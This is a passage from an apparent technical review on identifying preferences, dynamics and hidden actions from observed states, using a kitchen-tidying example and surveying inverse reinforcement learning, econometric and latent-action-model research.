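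p(x) is proportional to exp(U(x)/D).

Doubling both U and D leaves the density unchanged. Suppose a learner visits the kitchen at random times and finds that the temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If U(x) = −k(x − 20)²/2, the variance is D/k, so the learner can infer only that k equals D. The resident may care a great deal about the temperature and live in a draughty flat (k = D = 4 per hour), or may hardly care and live in a well-sealed one (k = D = 0.25).

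In the logit model, measuring w in units of the taste shocks was only a convention. Here, D includes the draughts, which have nothing to do with the resident's tastes, so comparing two residents by how tightly their temperatures cluster would partly measure how draughty their windows are.

A sequence of readings would separate U from D because it shows how quickly the temperature recovers from a disturbance. It returns most of the way to 20 degrees in about 15 minutes in the draughty flat and about four hours in the sealed one. But U may not come from the resident alone. If the landlord runs a central boiler that pulls every flat towards 20 degrees, the drift is the sum of the boiler's pull and the resident's, and even a complete record of temperatures can't separate the two.

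A cross-sectional survey also can't show whether a population is cycling through states, or in which direction. Suppose a survey of many kitchens finds a third clean, a third cluttered and a third dirty. The residents may let a clean kitchen become cluttered and then dirty, and then scrub it all at once. Or they may tidy a dirty kitchen in two stages, then throw a party that makes it dirty again. These cycles run in opposite directions, but as long as the residents aren't synchronised, the survey finds the same proportions.

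### Lessons from single cells

Biologists have studied this problem closely, because sequencing a cell's RNA shows which genes are active but destroys the cell. They see many cells at different stages of development and never the same cell twice. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from an equation that keeps account of the cells:

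∂c/∂t = −∇(cv) + Rc.

The density c of cells in a given state changes because cells flow in and out of that state with average velocity v, and because cells enter or leave the population at net rate R.

Even if we know c perfectly, v remains uncertain. Changing the assumptions about where cells enter and leave can change the inferred direction of development. Adding any circulation that keeps the density constant changes v without changing the snapshot. Knowing v also doesn't determine how individual cells move, because the same net flow can come from cells that all travel together or from cells that wander in every direction. Finally, cells that look alike may differ in some lasting way that wasn't measured, as the tidier and less tidy households did when the learner pooled their mornings.

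Weinreb and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that a cell's future depends only on its measured state, that noise is the same everywhere, and that cells do not circulate among states. They take the rates of entry and exit from earlier research. In a simulation of 200 cells developing into one of two types, their predictions of each cell's fate correlated 0.96 with the true fates when they supplied the correct noise level and rates. With fivefold errors in those inputs, the correlation fell to about 0.77. In another simulation, where cells oscillated before committing to a type, the method could not predict the fates of the uncommitted cells at all.

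On 3,803 real blood progenitor cells from mice, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with published experiments, excluding one disputed cell population. So strong assumptions can give good answers. But the biologists could check their predictions independently, because other researchers had grown such cells and seen what they became. A learner with only a survey of kitchens has no separate measurement of what the residents want.

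These limits still constrain biologists. The review *Mechanistic inference of stochastic gene expression from structured single-cell data* (2025) says it is challenging to distinguish between hypotheses using typical single-cell data, and recommends richer experiments. *Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (2025) analyses one kind of richer experiment, which compares ordinary cells with cells in which researchers have altered a particular gene.

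A snapshot can sometimes reveal how a system changes over time. *Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* (Joly-Smith, Wang and Hilfinger, 2021) shows that measuring several related molecules that respond at different speeds can reveal feedback, or a dependence on the cell cycle, from static data. Similarly, by recording the age of the dirt, the survey could distinguish cluttered kitchens that are getting cleaner from those that are getting dirtier. If old food has dried onto the plates, the kitchen was probably dirty before and is on its way to being clean. If the food is fresh, the kitchen was probably clean yesterday.

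### Good outcomes that nobody brought about

Entry and exit can create the appearance of preference even when no individual changes its behavior. In a hypothetical city, half of 1,000 restaurants have clean kitchens and half have dirty ones, and the owners never change their habits. Each year inspectors close a fifth of the remaining dirty restaurants. After five years, 500 clean and about 164 dirty kitchens remain, so the share of clean kitchens has risen from 50% to 75%. A learner who compared only the first and last surveys might conclude that owners had come to value cleanliness, when the change reflects the inspectors' preference. Tagged sequences, which follow each restaurant over time, would reveal the mistake because they would show dirty restaurants closing and none becoming clean.

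The way the learner collects data can have the same effect. If half of all kitchens are clean, and people let the learner in 90% of the time when their kitchen is clean but 60% of the time when it is messy, then 60% of the kitchens the learner sees will be clean.

People also choose environments that already suit them. Someone who likes quiet may move to a street that was quiet before they arrived. Their choice of where to live reveals this preference, so a learner that models them as choosing how much noise to make is modeling the wrong choice.

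In other cases, people made no choice that would reveal the preference. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes inferring people's preferences from surroundings they have already shaped, and gives the atmosphere as a case its method would miss. People want oxygen in the air, but it isn't there because of anything they did. The algorithm is given the environment's dynamics, so it would infer no preference for oxygen, just as it gives no weight to the position of a toy train that runs by itself.

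A learner that didn't know the environment's dynamics might infer that people put oxygen in the air, and so conclude correctly that they want it there. By the same reasoning, it would conclude wrongly that they want earthquakes and hay fever. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows the dynamics. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether people produced a given feature of the world, and the learner can't work out the dynamics from a single state.

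An algorithm can mistake a lack of evidence about a preference for indifference. When tidying has no effect, every w fits, so the algorithm should report the whole range. But if it has to return one number and starts from a prior centred on zero, it will return zero. A machine that took such a zero at face value would assign no penalty to using up the oxygen. Shah and colleagues think the problem matters little for household robots but may become important for more capable AI systems.

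### Can choices reveal the dynamics?

If the learner could discover the dynamics separately, it could allow for them when interpreting the outcomes. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) works out how much optimal choices could reveal about the dynamics under ideal conditions. The learner sees no transitions, but it knows which actions would be optimal in every state, for every reward of a given form. It is as if the learner could set the resident's tastes at will and see what the resident would do each time. How much the learner can discover about the dynamics this way depends on what the reward can be a function of.

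The learner finds out the least when the reward depends only on the state, r(s). A resident who likes a clean kitchen and doesn't mind the work will tidy if tidying helps at all, so the learner can tell whether q1 exceeds q0 but not by how much. In an example from Batra, the effect of an action also depends on the present state. In the kitchen, tidying might raise the chance of a clean morning by 40 percentage points after a messy evening and 20 after a clean one, or by 10 and 30 respectively. For any state-only reward, the optimal actions are the same in both cases.

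With rewards of the form r(s,a), the learner can also make tidying more and more unpleasant until the resident stops, and so measure how much tidying is worth to them. Batra proves that the optimal actions then determine the size of every advantage of one action over another, for every fixed policy that the person might follow afterwards. They still don't determine the dynamics. Write P(s,a) for the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s. Another set of dynamics, Q, gives the same optimal actions for every reward exactly when

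Q(s,a) = (P(s,a) + (1/γ)e_s(L − I))L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1, where e_s is a row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. If all the probabilities are positive, this allows n(n − 1) independent small changes to the dynamics of n states. In a kitchen where the evening's state can matter, that is two changes out of a possible four.

One of the two changes raises or lowers every chance of a clean morning by the same amount. This doesn't affect any comparison between tidying and resting, but it shifts the baseline a learner needs to interpret a clean rate. The other change trades the effect of tidying against how long cleanliness lasts. In the usual kitchen, tidying adds 70 percentage points to the chance of a clean morning, and the evening's state makes no difference. In another kitchen, tidying adds only 42 points, but a clean evening adds 50. After a messy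 evening, the chances of a clean morning there are 0.47 with tidying and 0.05 without; after a clean evening, they are 0.97 and 0.55. If γ is 0.8, lasting cleanliness multiplies the value of a clean kitchen by 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/0.6. Since 0.42/0.6 = 0.7, tidying has the same advantage in both kitchens.

Rewards that also depend on the next state, r(s,a,s'), work like bets. Suppose the resident wins 1 if tidying leaves the kitchen clean and loses 9 if it doesn't, with nothing else at stake. If q1 is 0.9, the bet is fair and they are indifferent between tidying and resting. If q1 is 0.8, they rest. Varying the stakes reveals every next-state probability in any state where the person has a choice. The probabilities in a state with only one available action can stay hidden only if rewarding visits to that state would never change which actions are optimal anywhere. Batra proves that this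 almost never happens if all the probabilities are positive and at least one state offers a choice.

So assuming a state-only reward helped most in inferring preferences when the dynamics were known, but it helps least in inferring the dynamics from choices. No real learner has data as rich as Batra's, because a resident has only one set of tastes, not every possible set, and outcome data don't even include the actions those tastes lead to.

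### Estimating both at once

Some methods still estimate reward and dynamics together. The main ones use recorded actions, and each needs a further assumption to choose among the pairs of reward and dynamics that fit the data.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, observe that choices are evidence about the dynamics. If walkers go round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, but the walkers may just dislike forests, so the method needs some way to tell the two apart. It maximises the probability of the observed choices and transitions together, assuming logit choice and a reward that is a weighted sum of a few known features.

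In their experiment, simulated agents crossed a map made from a satellite image, and the reward depended only on the brightness of the ground and on reaching a goal. All forest squares shared one set of transition probabilities for each direction of travel, and all open squares shared another. The researchers also assumed that the agents knew the true dynamics, because otherwise avoiding the forest would be evidence only of what the agents believed about the dynamics. Under these assumptions, the method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting transitions did, especially when there were few demonstrations.

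Much of the identification comes from the shared structure, because each recorded attempt to cross one patch of forest is evidence about every other patch. If the actions were missing, the observed kernel would combine the probabilities of choices and transitions, and without tighter restrictions the method could not distinguish a forest the agent avoids because it is dark from one that is difficult to cross. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) describes a different approach that never estimates the dynamics and starts from a prior over value functions. When the data support several value functions equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior.

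*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as known and infers the dynamics from experts' behaviour. It assumes that the actions experts take are all nearly as good as the best one, and that the actions they never take are worse by at least a margin ε. In the kitchen, suppose the learner knows that w = 2 and c = 1, and sees the resident tidy every night. With ε = 0.1, the assumption requires 2(q1 − q0) − 1 to be at least 0.1, so tidying must raise the chance of a clean kitchen by at least 55 percentage points. The learner can therefore infer something about what would follow a night of rest without having seen one.

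Infinitely many dynamics still satisfy such constraints, so Benac and colleagues compute a probability distribution over them or pick the ones closest to an estimate from counts. They assume the reward is known, and defend this for medical treatment because clinicians can say what a good outcome is, such as stable blood pressure. They also describe an extension that learns the reward, and report that it performs about as well as when the true reward is supplied. But a method can perform well without separating the reward from the dynamics. With c fixed at 1, a resident with w = 2 and a gap of 0.6 has the same reason to tidy as one with w = 1.5 and a gap of 0.8.

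Huang and colleagues assume, as in a model from physics, that a person's state and action together behave like a particle drifting down a potential ψ under random noise. This is the same model as the kitchen's temperature, with −ψ in place of U. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density of such particles changes over time, and Huang and colleagues use it to separate the drift from the noise and compute the transition probabilities. To recover the reward, they conjecture that ψ(s,a) equals −Q(s,a), the negative of the action's value. The reward is then Q(s,a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state and action.

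Huang and colleagues support the conjecture by showing that it makes long-run behaviour match logit choice. This shows only that the conjecture is compatible with a familiar model of behaviour. Their 2023 synthetic test used data generated from the conjecture itself, so its success shows that the algorithm can invert the model, not that people or cells follow it. In their 2025 revision, they still call the equivalence conjectured and limit the method to systems with Fokker–Planck dynamics.

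The conjecture also assumes that all drift in the state reflects what the agent values. If heat leaks out of the kitchen in winter, the leak is part of the drift, and the method would treat it as the agent's preference for a colder kitchen.

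## When can hidden choices be recovered from states alone?

Suppose the learner has no camera to record actions but knows the dynamics, perhaps from testing what tidying does in many similar kitchens. In each state s, the observed kernel is an average of the known next-state distributions P(·|s,a), weighted by the unknown choice probabilities π(a|s). Each possible next state therefore gives the learner one linear equation in these probabilities.

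Under logit choice, these equations have a single solution exactly when the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. If two policies π and π' give the same kernel, then weighting each action's distribution by π(a|s) − π'(a|s) gives a sum of zero. If the distributions are independent, every one of these differences must be zero, so the policies are the same. If the distributions are not independent, they sum to zero under some weights that are not all zero. These weights add up to zero because each distribution adds up to 1, so adding a small multiple of them to π gives another valid policy with the same kernel.

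With two actions, independence only requires that q1 and q0 differ. With three, we can't recover how often the resident takes each action from whether the kitchen is clean or messy, because there are never more independent distributions than states. Suppose the resident sometimes gives the counter a quick wipe, which leads to a clean morning 55% of the time. A clean rate of 62% then fits both someone who tidies on 60% of nights and never wipes, and someone who tidies on 40%, wipes on 40% and rests on 20% (0.36 + 0.22 + 0.04 = 0.62).

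Recording states in more detail can help. Suppose the states are clean, cluttered and dirty, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 after tidying and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after resting. If wiping gives 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05, the learner can recover all three choice probabilities. If wiping instead gives 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, it has the same results as tossing a coin to decide between tidying and resting, so the learner can't tell whether the resident wipes, however many mornings it observes.

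Even when independence holds, the estimate of π can be imprecise. In the two-action kitchen, the learner finds π by dividing by q1 − q0, so a small gap magnifies sampling error. After 10,000 mornings, a standard error of half a percentage point in the clean rate becomes 0.7 of a point in π when the gap is 0.7, and 7 points when it is 0.07. More data doesn't reduce errors caused by wrong assumptions about the dynamics. If the learner assumes q0 is 0.2 but it is really 0.3, a clean rate of 62% means the resident tidies on 53% of nights, not 60%.

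### Effects that stay put while choices move

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics needs an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable affects people's choices but not the effects of those choices. Hu and Xin (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Structural Models with Unobserved Choices*, show that time can be that variable. In their example, an executive close to retirement has less and less reason to work hard. The effect of hard work on the firm stays the same, so if the firm's results change from year to year, the executive's effort must have changed.

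The kitchen's resident might tidy less as a known move-out date approaches. Suppose the learner scores the kitchen's cleanliness each morning, using any number, and looks only at mornings that follow evenings with the same score. The morning score averages e1 after tidying and e0 after resting, plus random noise with a mean of zero. The noise has the same distribution for both actions and on every date. Only p, the chance of tidying, changes between periods.

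Each period gives the learner a mean μ, a variance v and a third central moment t (the average cubed distance from the mean, which measures how lopsided the scores are). Write A for e1 + e0 and B for e1e0, and let σ² and κ be the variance and third moment of the noise. Then

μ = pe1 + (1 − p)e0,

v = (e1 − μ)(μ − e0) + σ² = Aμ − B − μ² + σ²,

t = (Aμ − B − μ²)(A − 2μ) + κ.

The learner doesn't know σ² or κ, but they are the same in both periods, so subtracting one period's moments from the other's removes them. The difference in variances also removes B, so it gives A. The difference in third moments then gives B. The two effects are the roots of x² − Ax + B = 0, and p is (μ − e0)/(e1 − e0) in each period.

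Take effects of 1 and 0, tidying rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and symmetric noise with a variance of 1:

| Period | Chance of tidying | Mean | Variance | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 | −0.048 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.21 | 0.084 |

The learner sees only the last three columns. The variances give 0.03 = 0.3A − 0.27, so A is 1. The third moments give −0.132 = −0.132 + 0.6B, so B is 0. The equation x² − x = 0 has roots 1 and 0, and the calculated tidying rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

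Means and variances alone wouldn't have been enough. Effects of 1.2 and −0.2, tidying rates of 0.57 and 0.36, and noise with a variance of 0.76 would also match the means and variances in both periods. But the third moments would then differ between periods by 0.276 instead of 0.132.

When p and the effects are known, the learner can also recover the whole distribution of scores after tidying. It takes 0.7 times the early distribution, subtracts 0.4 times the late one, and divides the result by 0.3. The contributions from nights of rest cancel, so the noise doesn't need to have any particular shape.

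### Which action is which?

The algebra recovers two effects but not which action produces each. In the example, one action raises the score by 1 and the resident takes it on 60% of early nights, but we can't tell from the scores whether that action is tidying. Hu and Xin resolve this by assuming that the chance of exceeding any given score is at least as high with effort as with shirking.

If reward depends only on the state, the learner needs to know how often the resident takes the action that improves the kitchen, but not what that action is called. The names matter when the learner has outside information about an action. Suppose the learner knows that tidying itself lowers reward by 1, and let w be the value of one more point of cleanliness. Early on, the resident takes the improving action 60% of the time. If that action is tidying, then w − 1 = 0.4 and w is 1.4. If the learner mixes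 up the names, it will think that tidying lowers the cleanliness score and that the resident tidies on 40% of nights. It will then solve −w − 1 = −0.4 and conclude that w is −0.6.

### What if the effects changed too?

Recovering the choices depends heavily on the assumption that effects are stable, which the learner can test only weakly from the recorded states. Hu and Xin point out that the learner can check whether the means differ between periods and whether A² − 4B is positive, which makes the roots real and distinct. But suppose the resident never tidies, and the mean score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 because building work next door starts covering everything in dust, while the variance and third moment stay the same. The formulas give A = 0.9 and B = 0.18, which pass both checks, and the roots are 0.6 and 0.3. The learner would conclude that the resident tidied every night before the building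 work and never afterwards.

The noise must also be independent of the action. If tidying made the morning score more predictable as well as higher, the variance would change with p for a second reason, and anyone using the formulas would wrongly attribute all of the change to the gap between the effects.

People also differ in ways the learner can't see. Hu and Xin allow for this by using longer records of each person. Three periods of states are enough if each person's hidden type is fixed, and five are enough if it changes over time. The extra periods let the learner work out the observed kernel for each type before separating choices from effects.

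When the horizon is infinite, the learner can't use changes in behavior over time to recover hidden choices, because the resident faces the same decision whenever the kitchen is in the same state, and their choice probabilities stay constant. The learner then needs another variable that affects the resident's preferences but not how the kitchen changes after a given choice. Guests who are due at noon might qualify, because they give the resident a reason to tidy tonight but arrive after the morning inspection. Tiredness probably wouldn't, because a tired person may also tidy badly. When several people or firms interact, each one's circumstances can serve as the variable for the others. For instance, a rival's capacity affects how much a firm invests but needn't affect what the investment does to the firm's own capacity.

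### When the kitchen is only clean or messy

Hu and Xin's basic method needs a continuous state. If the learner records only whether the kitchen is clean, the variance and third moment add no information because the clean rate determines both. Observing T periods with different tidying rates gives T equations in T + 2 unknowns (the T tidying rates, q1 and q0), so the learner is two equations short however many periods it observes.

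A second discrete variable can make the hidden choice recoverable if it is independent of the first once we know the action. Suppose the learner also records whether the bin is full. Tidying tends to clean the kitchen and empty the bin, but the kitchen and the bin don't otherwise affect each other. If tidying leaves the bin empty 80% of the time, resting leaves it empty 10% of the time, and the resident tidies on 60% of nights, then 44% of mornings have both a clean kitchen and an empty bin. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 32%. The excess is evidence of a hidden common cause, and Hu and Xin treat the two variables as separate measurements of the same unseen choice.

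The observed frequencies give exactly as many equations as there are unknowns. There are four possible evenings (kitchen clean or messy, bin full or empty), and for each one the learner sees how often the four possible mornings follow. This gives three free numbers per evening, or twelve equations in total. The twelve unknowns are four chances for the kitchen, four for the bin and four tidying rates. Hu and Xin solve the system by writing the frequencies for each evening as a matrix. They multiply these matrices and their inverses so that the bin's chances cancel, and the eigenvectors of the result are the kitchen's next-state distributions, one for each action. An ordering assumption again determines which distribution belongs to which action.

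The eigenvectors are unique only if the eigenvalues differ. With two actions, this means a messy kitchen must multiply the odds of tidying by a different factor when the bin is full than when it is empty. Under logit choice, this condition fails if the resident looks only one night ahead and values the kitchen and the bin separately. Each then adds its own term to the log odds, so the factor is the same in both cases and the decomposition can't separate the actions. Conditional independence can also fail, for example if a friend sometimes comes round to cook, which dirties the pans and fills the bin on the same night.

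With a single discrete variable, the learner can instead get the missing equations from the model of choice, since the tidying rates must all come from one set of preferences. Hu and Xin note that this identifies the model only locally, meaning no other parameters near the true ones fit, but distant ones might.

### Simulated people and real governors

Hu and Xin tested their estimator on simulated people whose utility was 0.8 times a continuous state minus 0.3 for effort. They fixed the discount factor at its true value of 0.95, followed each person for ten periods, and ran the simulation 100 times for each of four versions of the state's dynamics. With 10,000 people, the estimates averaged 0.84 to 0.88 for the state and 0.33 to 0.35 for effort. In three of the four versions, the implied choice probabilities were very close to those in the simulated data, even though the estimator did not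 use the simulated choices.

The method roughly works, but all of these averages were too high, and larger samples didn't reliably help. Going from 100 people to 10,000 brought the average for effort closer to the truth in three of the four versions, but moved the average for the state further away in three of the four. In the simplest version, estimates of the parameter whose true value was 0.8 averaged 0.851 with 100 people and 0.866 with 10,000. Their spread across repetitions grew from 0.003 to 0.014, although it should have shrunk as sampling error fell. Something other than sampling error seems to affect these estimates, perhaps the polynomials that approximate the dynamics or the numerical search. In a separate simulation with one binary state, the estimates averaged 0.79 but had a standard deviation of 0.37, nearly half the true value.

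The 2019 paper also applies the method to 142 US state governors who served four-year terms between 1950 and 2000 and could not stand again. The hidden choice is whether a governor makes an effort or shirks in a given year, and the state variable is the logarithm of spending per head. Hu and Xin estimate that the chance of shirking rose from 60% in the first year of the term to 78% in the fourth. It rose from 82% to 97% for governors barred from a second term, and from 34% to 55% for those in their second term. Hu and Xin suggest that re-elected governors work harder because voters had selected more capable people.

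These numbers depend on labeling the action that raises spending "effort". A governor elected to cut the budget might work hard at lowering it, and the model would classify that as shirking. It is also doubtful that the actions' effects are stable, because new governors usually inherit their predecessor's budget, so first-year spending may respond less to anything they do. The estimated effects of effort and shirking are also hard to tell apart. Hu and Xin report that effort improves the next year's state on average, but near the sample's average spending, the published coefficients imply that log spending is about 0.03 higher under shirking, a gap small enough to come from rounding.

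Estimating what governors want requires further assumptions. Even a complete record of choices would leave one number per state undetermined, so Hu and Xin assume that utility rises linearly with log spending and falls by a fixed amount with effort. They also don't estimate the discount factor. Their estimate of the coefficient on log spending is 16.1, with a standard error of 7.3, but a different functional form could give a different estimate from the same choice probabilities. The abstract of the revised version, Hu and Xin (2020), *Identification and estimation of dynamic structural models with unobserved choices*, keeps the theory and simulations but no longer mentions governors.

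### Many people with the same dynamics

The person's identity can replace the date as the excluded variable. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. The set may be faulty, or someone out of view may have a remote control. A fault is the natural explanation if the channel changes equally often for every viewer, but if the sets are identical and it changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be affecting it.

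Schur first proves that one demonstrator (a person whose behaviour the learner has on record) isn't enough to recover the hidden choices. If two next states are equally likely, the person may be choosing evenly between two actions that each lead to a different state with certainty, or evenly between two that each reach their intended state three quarters of the time and the other state otherwise. With several demonstrators, Schur puts each person's next-state distribution from a given state in a column of a matrix. It then factors this matrix into a matrix of action effects that everyone shares and a matrix of choice probabilities with a column for each person. Many pairs of factors usually fit, so Schur selects the one whose action effects span the smallest volume. This assumes the actions have no more influence than is needed to explain the differences between people.

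In the clean-or-messy kitchen, the volume is the gap between q1 and q0. Three households might tidy on 90%, 60% and 30% of nights, with the usual q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.2. Their clean rates are then 0.83, 0.62 and 0.41. The smallest gap that covers all three rates is from 0.41 to 0.83, so the method would estimate that the first household always tidies, the second tidies half the time, and the third never does. The second household would look indifferent between tidying and resting, although its true log odds of tidying are 0.4.

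Schur's theorem excludes this case by requiring the choice probabilities to be "sufficiently scattered". With two actions, that means one demonstrator always takes the first and another always takes the second. With any number of actions, the condition implies that for each action in each state, some demonstrator never takes it. Logit choice gives every action some probability, so people who follow it never meet the condition exactly, but they can come close. For example, households that tidy on 99% and 1% of nights have clean rates of 0.893 and 0.207, which are good estimates of q1 (0.9) and q0 (0.2). When no household is that extreme, the observed rates still bound the effects, since q1 can't be below the highest clean rate and q0 can't be above the lowest.

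Hu and Xin do not need such extreme people, because they assume additive noise and a continuous state, which let them work out effects beyond the range of the observed averages. Schur makes no assumption about the noise but needs a stronger condition on behaviour.

The theorem also requires the action effects to be linearly independent, the same condition as when the dynamics were known. If two actions have the same effect in some state, Schur's method can recover their combined probability there but not how it divides between them. Schur calls this limit intrinsic, meaning that no other method could do better with the same data.

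As with Hu and Xin, the actions come without names, and the same label may refer to different actions in different states. "Action 1" might be tidying after messy evenings and resting after clean ones. Schur proves that labels can't switch like this if states form a connected continuum and the effects of each action vary smoothly across it, because the labels would have to jump somewhere. A little data with labelled actions is then enough to identify the actions in every state. In a kitchen with separate states, the learner would need labelled examples for each one.

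The exclusion restriction requires the dynamics to be identical for everyone, but households often violate it. For example, one may have a better dishwasher, and another may have a teenager. A household that eats out more than its neighbours will look tidier even if their cleaning habits are the same. So the learner should compare people only when there is reason to think that their kitchens have the same dynamics.

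### Actions learned from video

Robotics researchers want to recover hidden actions because the internet holds vast amounts of video of people doing things, but no record of the commands that would make a robot do the same. Latent action models are meant to fill this gap. One network, the inverse model, takes two successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, the latent action. Another, the forward model, predicts the second frame from only the first frame and the code. Training reduces the prediction error, so the code has to carry whatever the first frame doesn't reveal about the second. In LAPO, a method Schmidt and Jiang introduced, a third network then learns to predict the code from the present frame, as a kind of policy, and a small labelled dataset is used to translate codes into real actions.

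Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, asks when such codes correspond to the true actions. This requires that an action taken in a given state always receives the same code, that the code means the same thing in every state, and that different actions have different codes. Training can reach zero prediction error without producing useful codes. If the code is large enough, the inverse model can copy the whole second frame into it. And if the person always takes the same action in a given state, such as tidying after every messy evening and resting after every clean one, the forward model can predict the next frame from the present one alone, so the code can be constant.

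Lachapelle proves that a version of LAPO with discrete codes and a penalty on random coding recovers the actions up to relabelling, under four conditions. The effect of each action must vary continuously with the state. Different actions must always have different effects. The states in which people take a given action must form one connected region, so that the code for that action can't change within it. The regions for any two actions must share at least one state, where their different effects force the model to give them different codes.

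The theorem also assumes that the state and the action together determine the next state, which isn't true of the kitchen. Given two codes, a model can predict the morning perfectly by using one for "it will be clean" and the other for "it will be messy", but the codes then represent results rather than choices. With the usual numbers, 13% of the mornings coded as clean followed a night of rest, and 16% of those coded as messy followed a night of tidying. The clean code would appear on 62% of nights both for the household that tidies on 60% of nights and for the one that tidies on 30% and often eats out, so the close match in the first household doesn't show that the code has recovered its choices.

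### When the background moves

Most video contains movement that the person filmed doesn't control. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyse how this affects a latent action model whose two networks are linear. They split each change between frames into a part caused by the action and a part caused by everything else, such as traffic seen through a window. They prove that, if the outside changes vary enough, no code that achieves the lowest prediction error can be independent of them. This is because the forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the traffic, but only the inverse model receives that frame as input, so the code has to carry information about the traffic.

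They found the same leak in a trained robotics model, using pairs of recordings that showed the same movement by different-looking robots. They took the first frame from one recording and the second frame from the other. If the code had contained only the movement, the forward model would have drawn the first robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something close to the second robot's frame, so the code contained that robot's appearance.

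In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of visual distractors in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They put moving videos behind the figures, shook the camera and changed the figures' colours. LAPO did badly. Their modified version, LAOM, predicts learned features instead of pixels and uses codes with 8,192 dimensions instead of 128, among other changes. A linear readout recovered the true actions from LAOM's codes about eight times as accurately as from LAPO's.

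Nikulin and colleagues point out that such a readout can be misleading, because it shows that the code contains the actions but doesn't show how much else it contains. They had enlarged the code partly so that it could describe everything that moved. A policy trained on these codes did only slightly better than one trained directly on the few available action labels. When the researchers also used those labels (2.5% of the full set) while learning the codes, performance rose about fourfold, to 44% of what a policy trained on every action achieves. Restricting the codes to a discrete set made them worse, even with still backgrounds. Lachapelle's theorem supports using discrete codes, but it assumes discrete actions, and the actions of these simulated bodies are continuous.

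Other researchers have tried to separate the actor from the background. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that LAPO's performance falls by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 when camera and colour changes are added. Dividing the scene into objects first improved on LAPO by about half in both settings, though the method uses some action labels to choose which objects matter. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to keep the background out of the codes without using any action labels while learning them.

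The strongest results so far come from Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*. Their model compresses each frame into a short description and trains it to pick out its own frame from others nearby in the same video. Wallpaper and the colour of a robot's arm look the same in all of these frames, so they are no help, but the arm's position is. To test the codes, Xie and colleagues froze either the figure's motion or the background's and measured how much the codes changed. In the table, action error is the error of a linear readout of the true actions, and the return, a measure of success at the task, comes from a policy whose codes were translated with 32 labelled recordings:

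| Model | Background's share of the code's response | Action error, hopping task | Return, hopping task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 76% | 16.55 | 0.07 |
| LAOM | 40% | 2.70 | 0.11 |
| Xie and colleagues | 9% | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| LAOM trained with 32,000 action labels | 27% | 1.04 | 0.27 |

The new model also had higher returns than LAOM with 32,000 labels on the other three tasks, so labels are less necessary during training than Nikulin and colleagues' title suggests. Instead of labels, the new model relies on the assumption that the actor's pose changes more distinctively from frame to frame than anything else in the video, which may not hold on a crowded street. The hardest task, controlling a humanoid, is still mostly unsolved, with a return of 0.06.

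All of these tests relied on knowing the true actions. Without the true actions, a researcher has little evidence that a model has recovered them, because a model that encodes traffic can also predict frames very well. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) treats accurate reconstruction as weak evidence that a code captures control. It recommends checking that the code predicts effects the actor can control and stays the same when the camera or background changes.

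Xie and colleagues' model keeps the actor's pose and discards the scene. This suits a robot that has to copy a movement, but a learner interested in preferences also needs to know what the movement was for. If the goal was a clean kitchen, the learner would have to track the state of the kitchen separately. The model also can't recover a pose if the record is one photograph each morning with nobody in it.

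## What bounds remain when choices cannot be recovered?

Often a learner doesn't know the dynamics exactly and has no variable that affects only choices. If it knows roughly what tidying does, it still can't work out how often the resident tidies, but it can rule out some frequencies. Sometimes that is enough to show whether the resident finds tidying worth the effort.

Rearranging the mixture equation gives

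π = (m − q0)/(q1 − q0),

and dividing π by 1 − π gives the odds of tidying:

π/(1 − π) = (m − q0)/(q1 − m).

Under logit choice, the log odds of tidying equal its net value, w(q1 − q0) − c. This value is positive when the clean rate m is closer to q1 than to q0.

Suppose m = 0.55. If the learner knows only that q0 ≤ m ≤ q1, then π can be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose the learner also knows from similar kitchens that q1 is between 0.6 and 0.9 and q0 is between 0.2 and 0.5. Raising either number lowers π, so π is largest when both are at their lowest, (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.875, and smallest when both are at their highest, (0.55 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.125. The table shows how further assumptions narrow the range. The third row might apply if a broken wrist had kept the resident from tidying for a long time, so that the learner could measure q0 directly.

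| What the learner assumes, with m = 0.55 | Share of nights tidied | Net value of tidying |
|---|---|---|
| q0 ≤ 0.55 ≤ q1 | 0 to 1 | anything |
| q1 from 0.6 to 0.9, q0 from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.125 to 0.875 | −1.95 to 1.95 |
| q1 from 0.6 to 0.9, q0 = 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0 to 1.95 |
| q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

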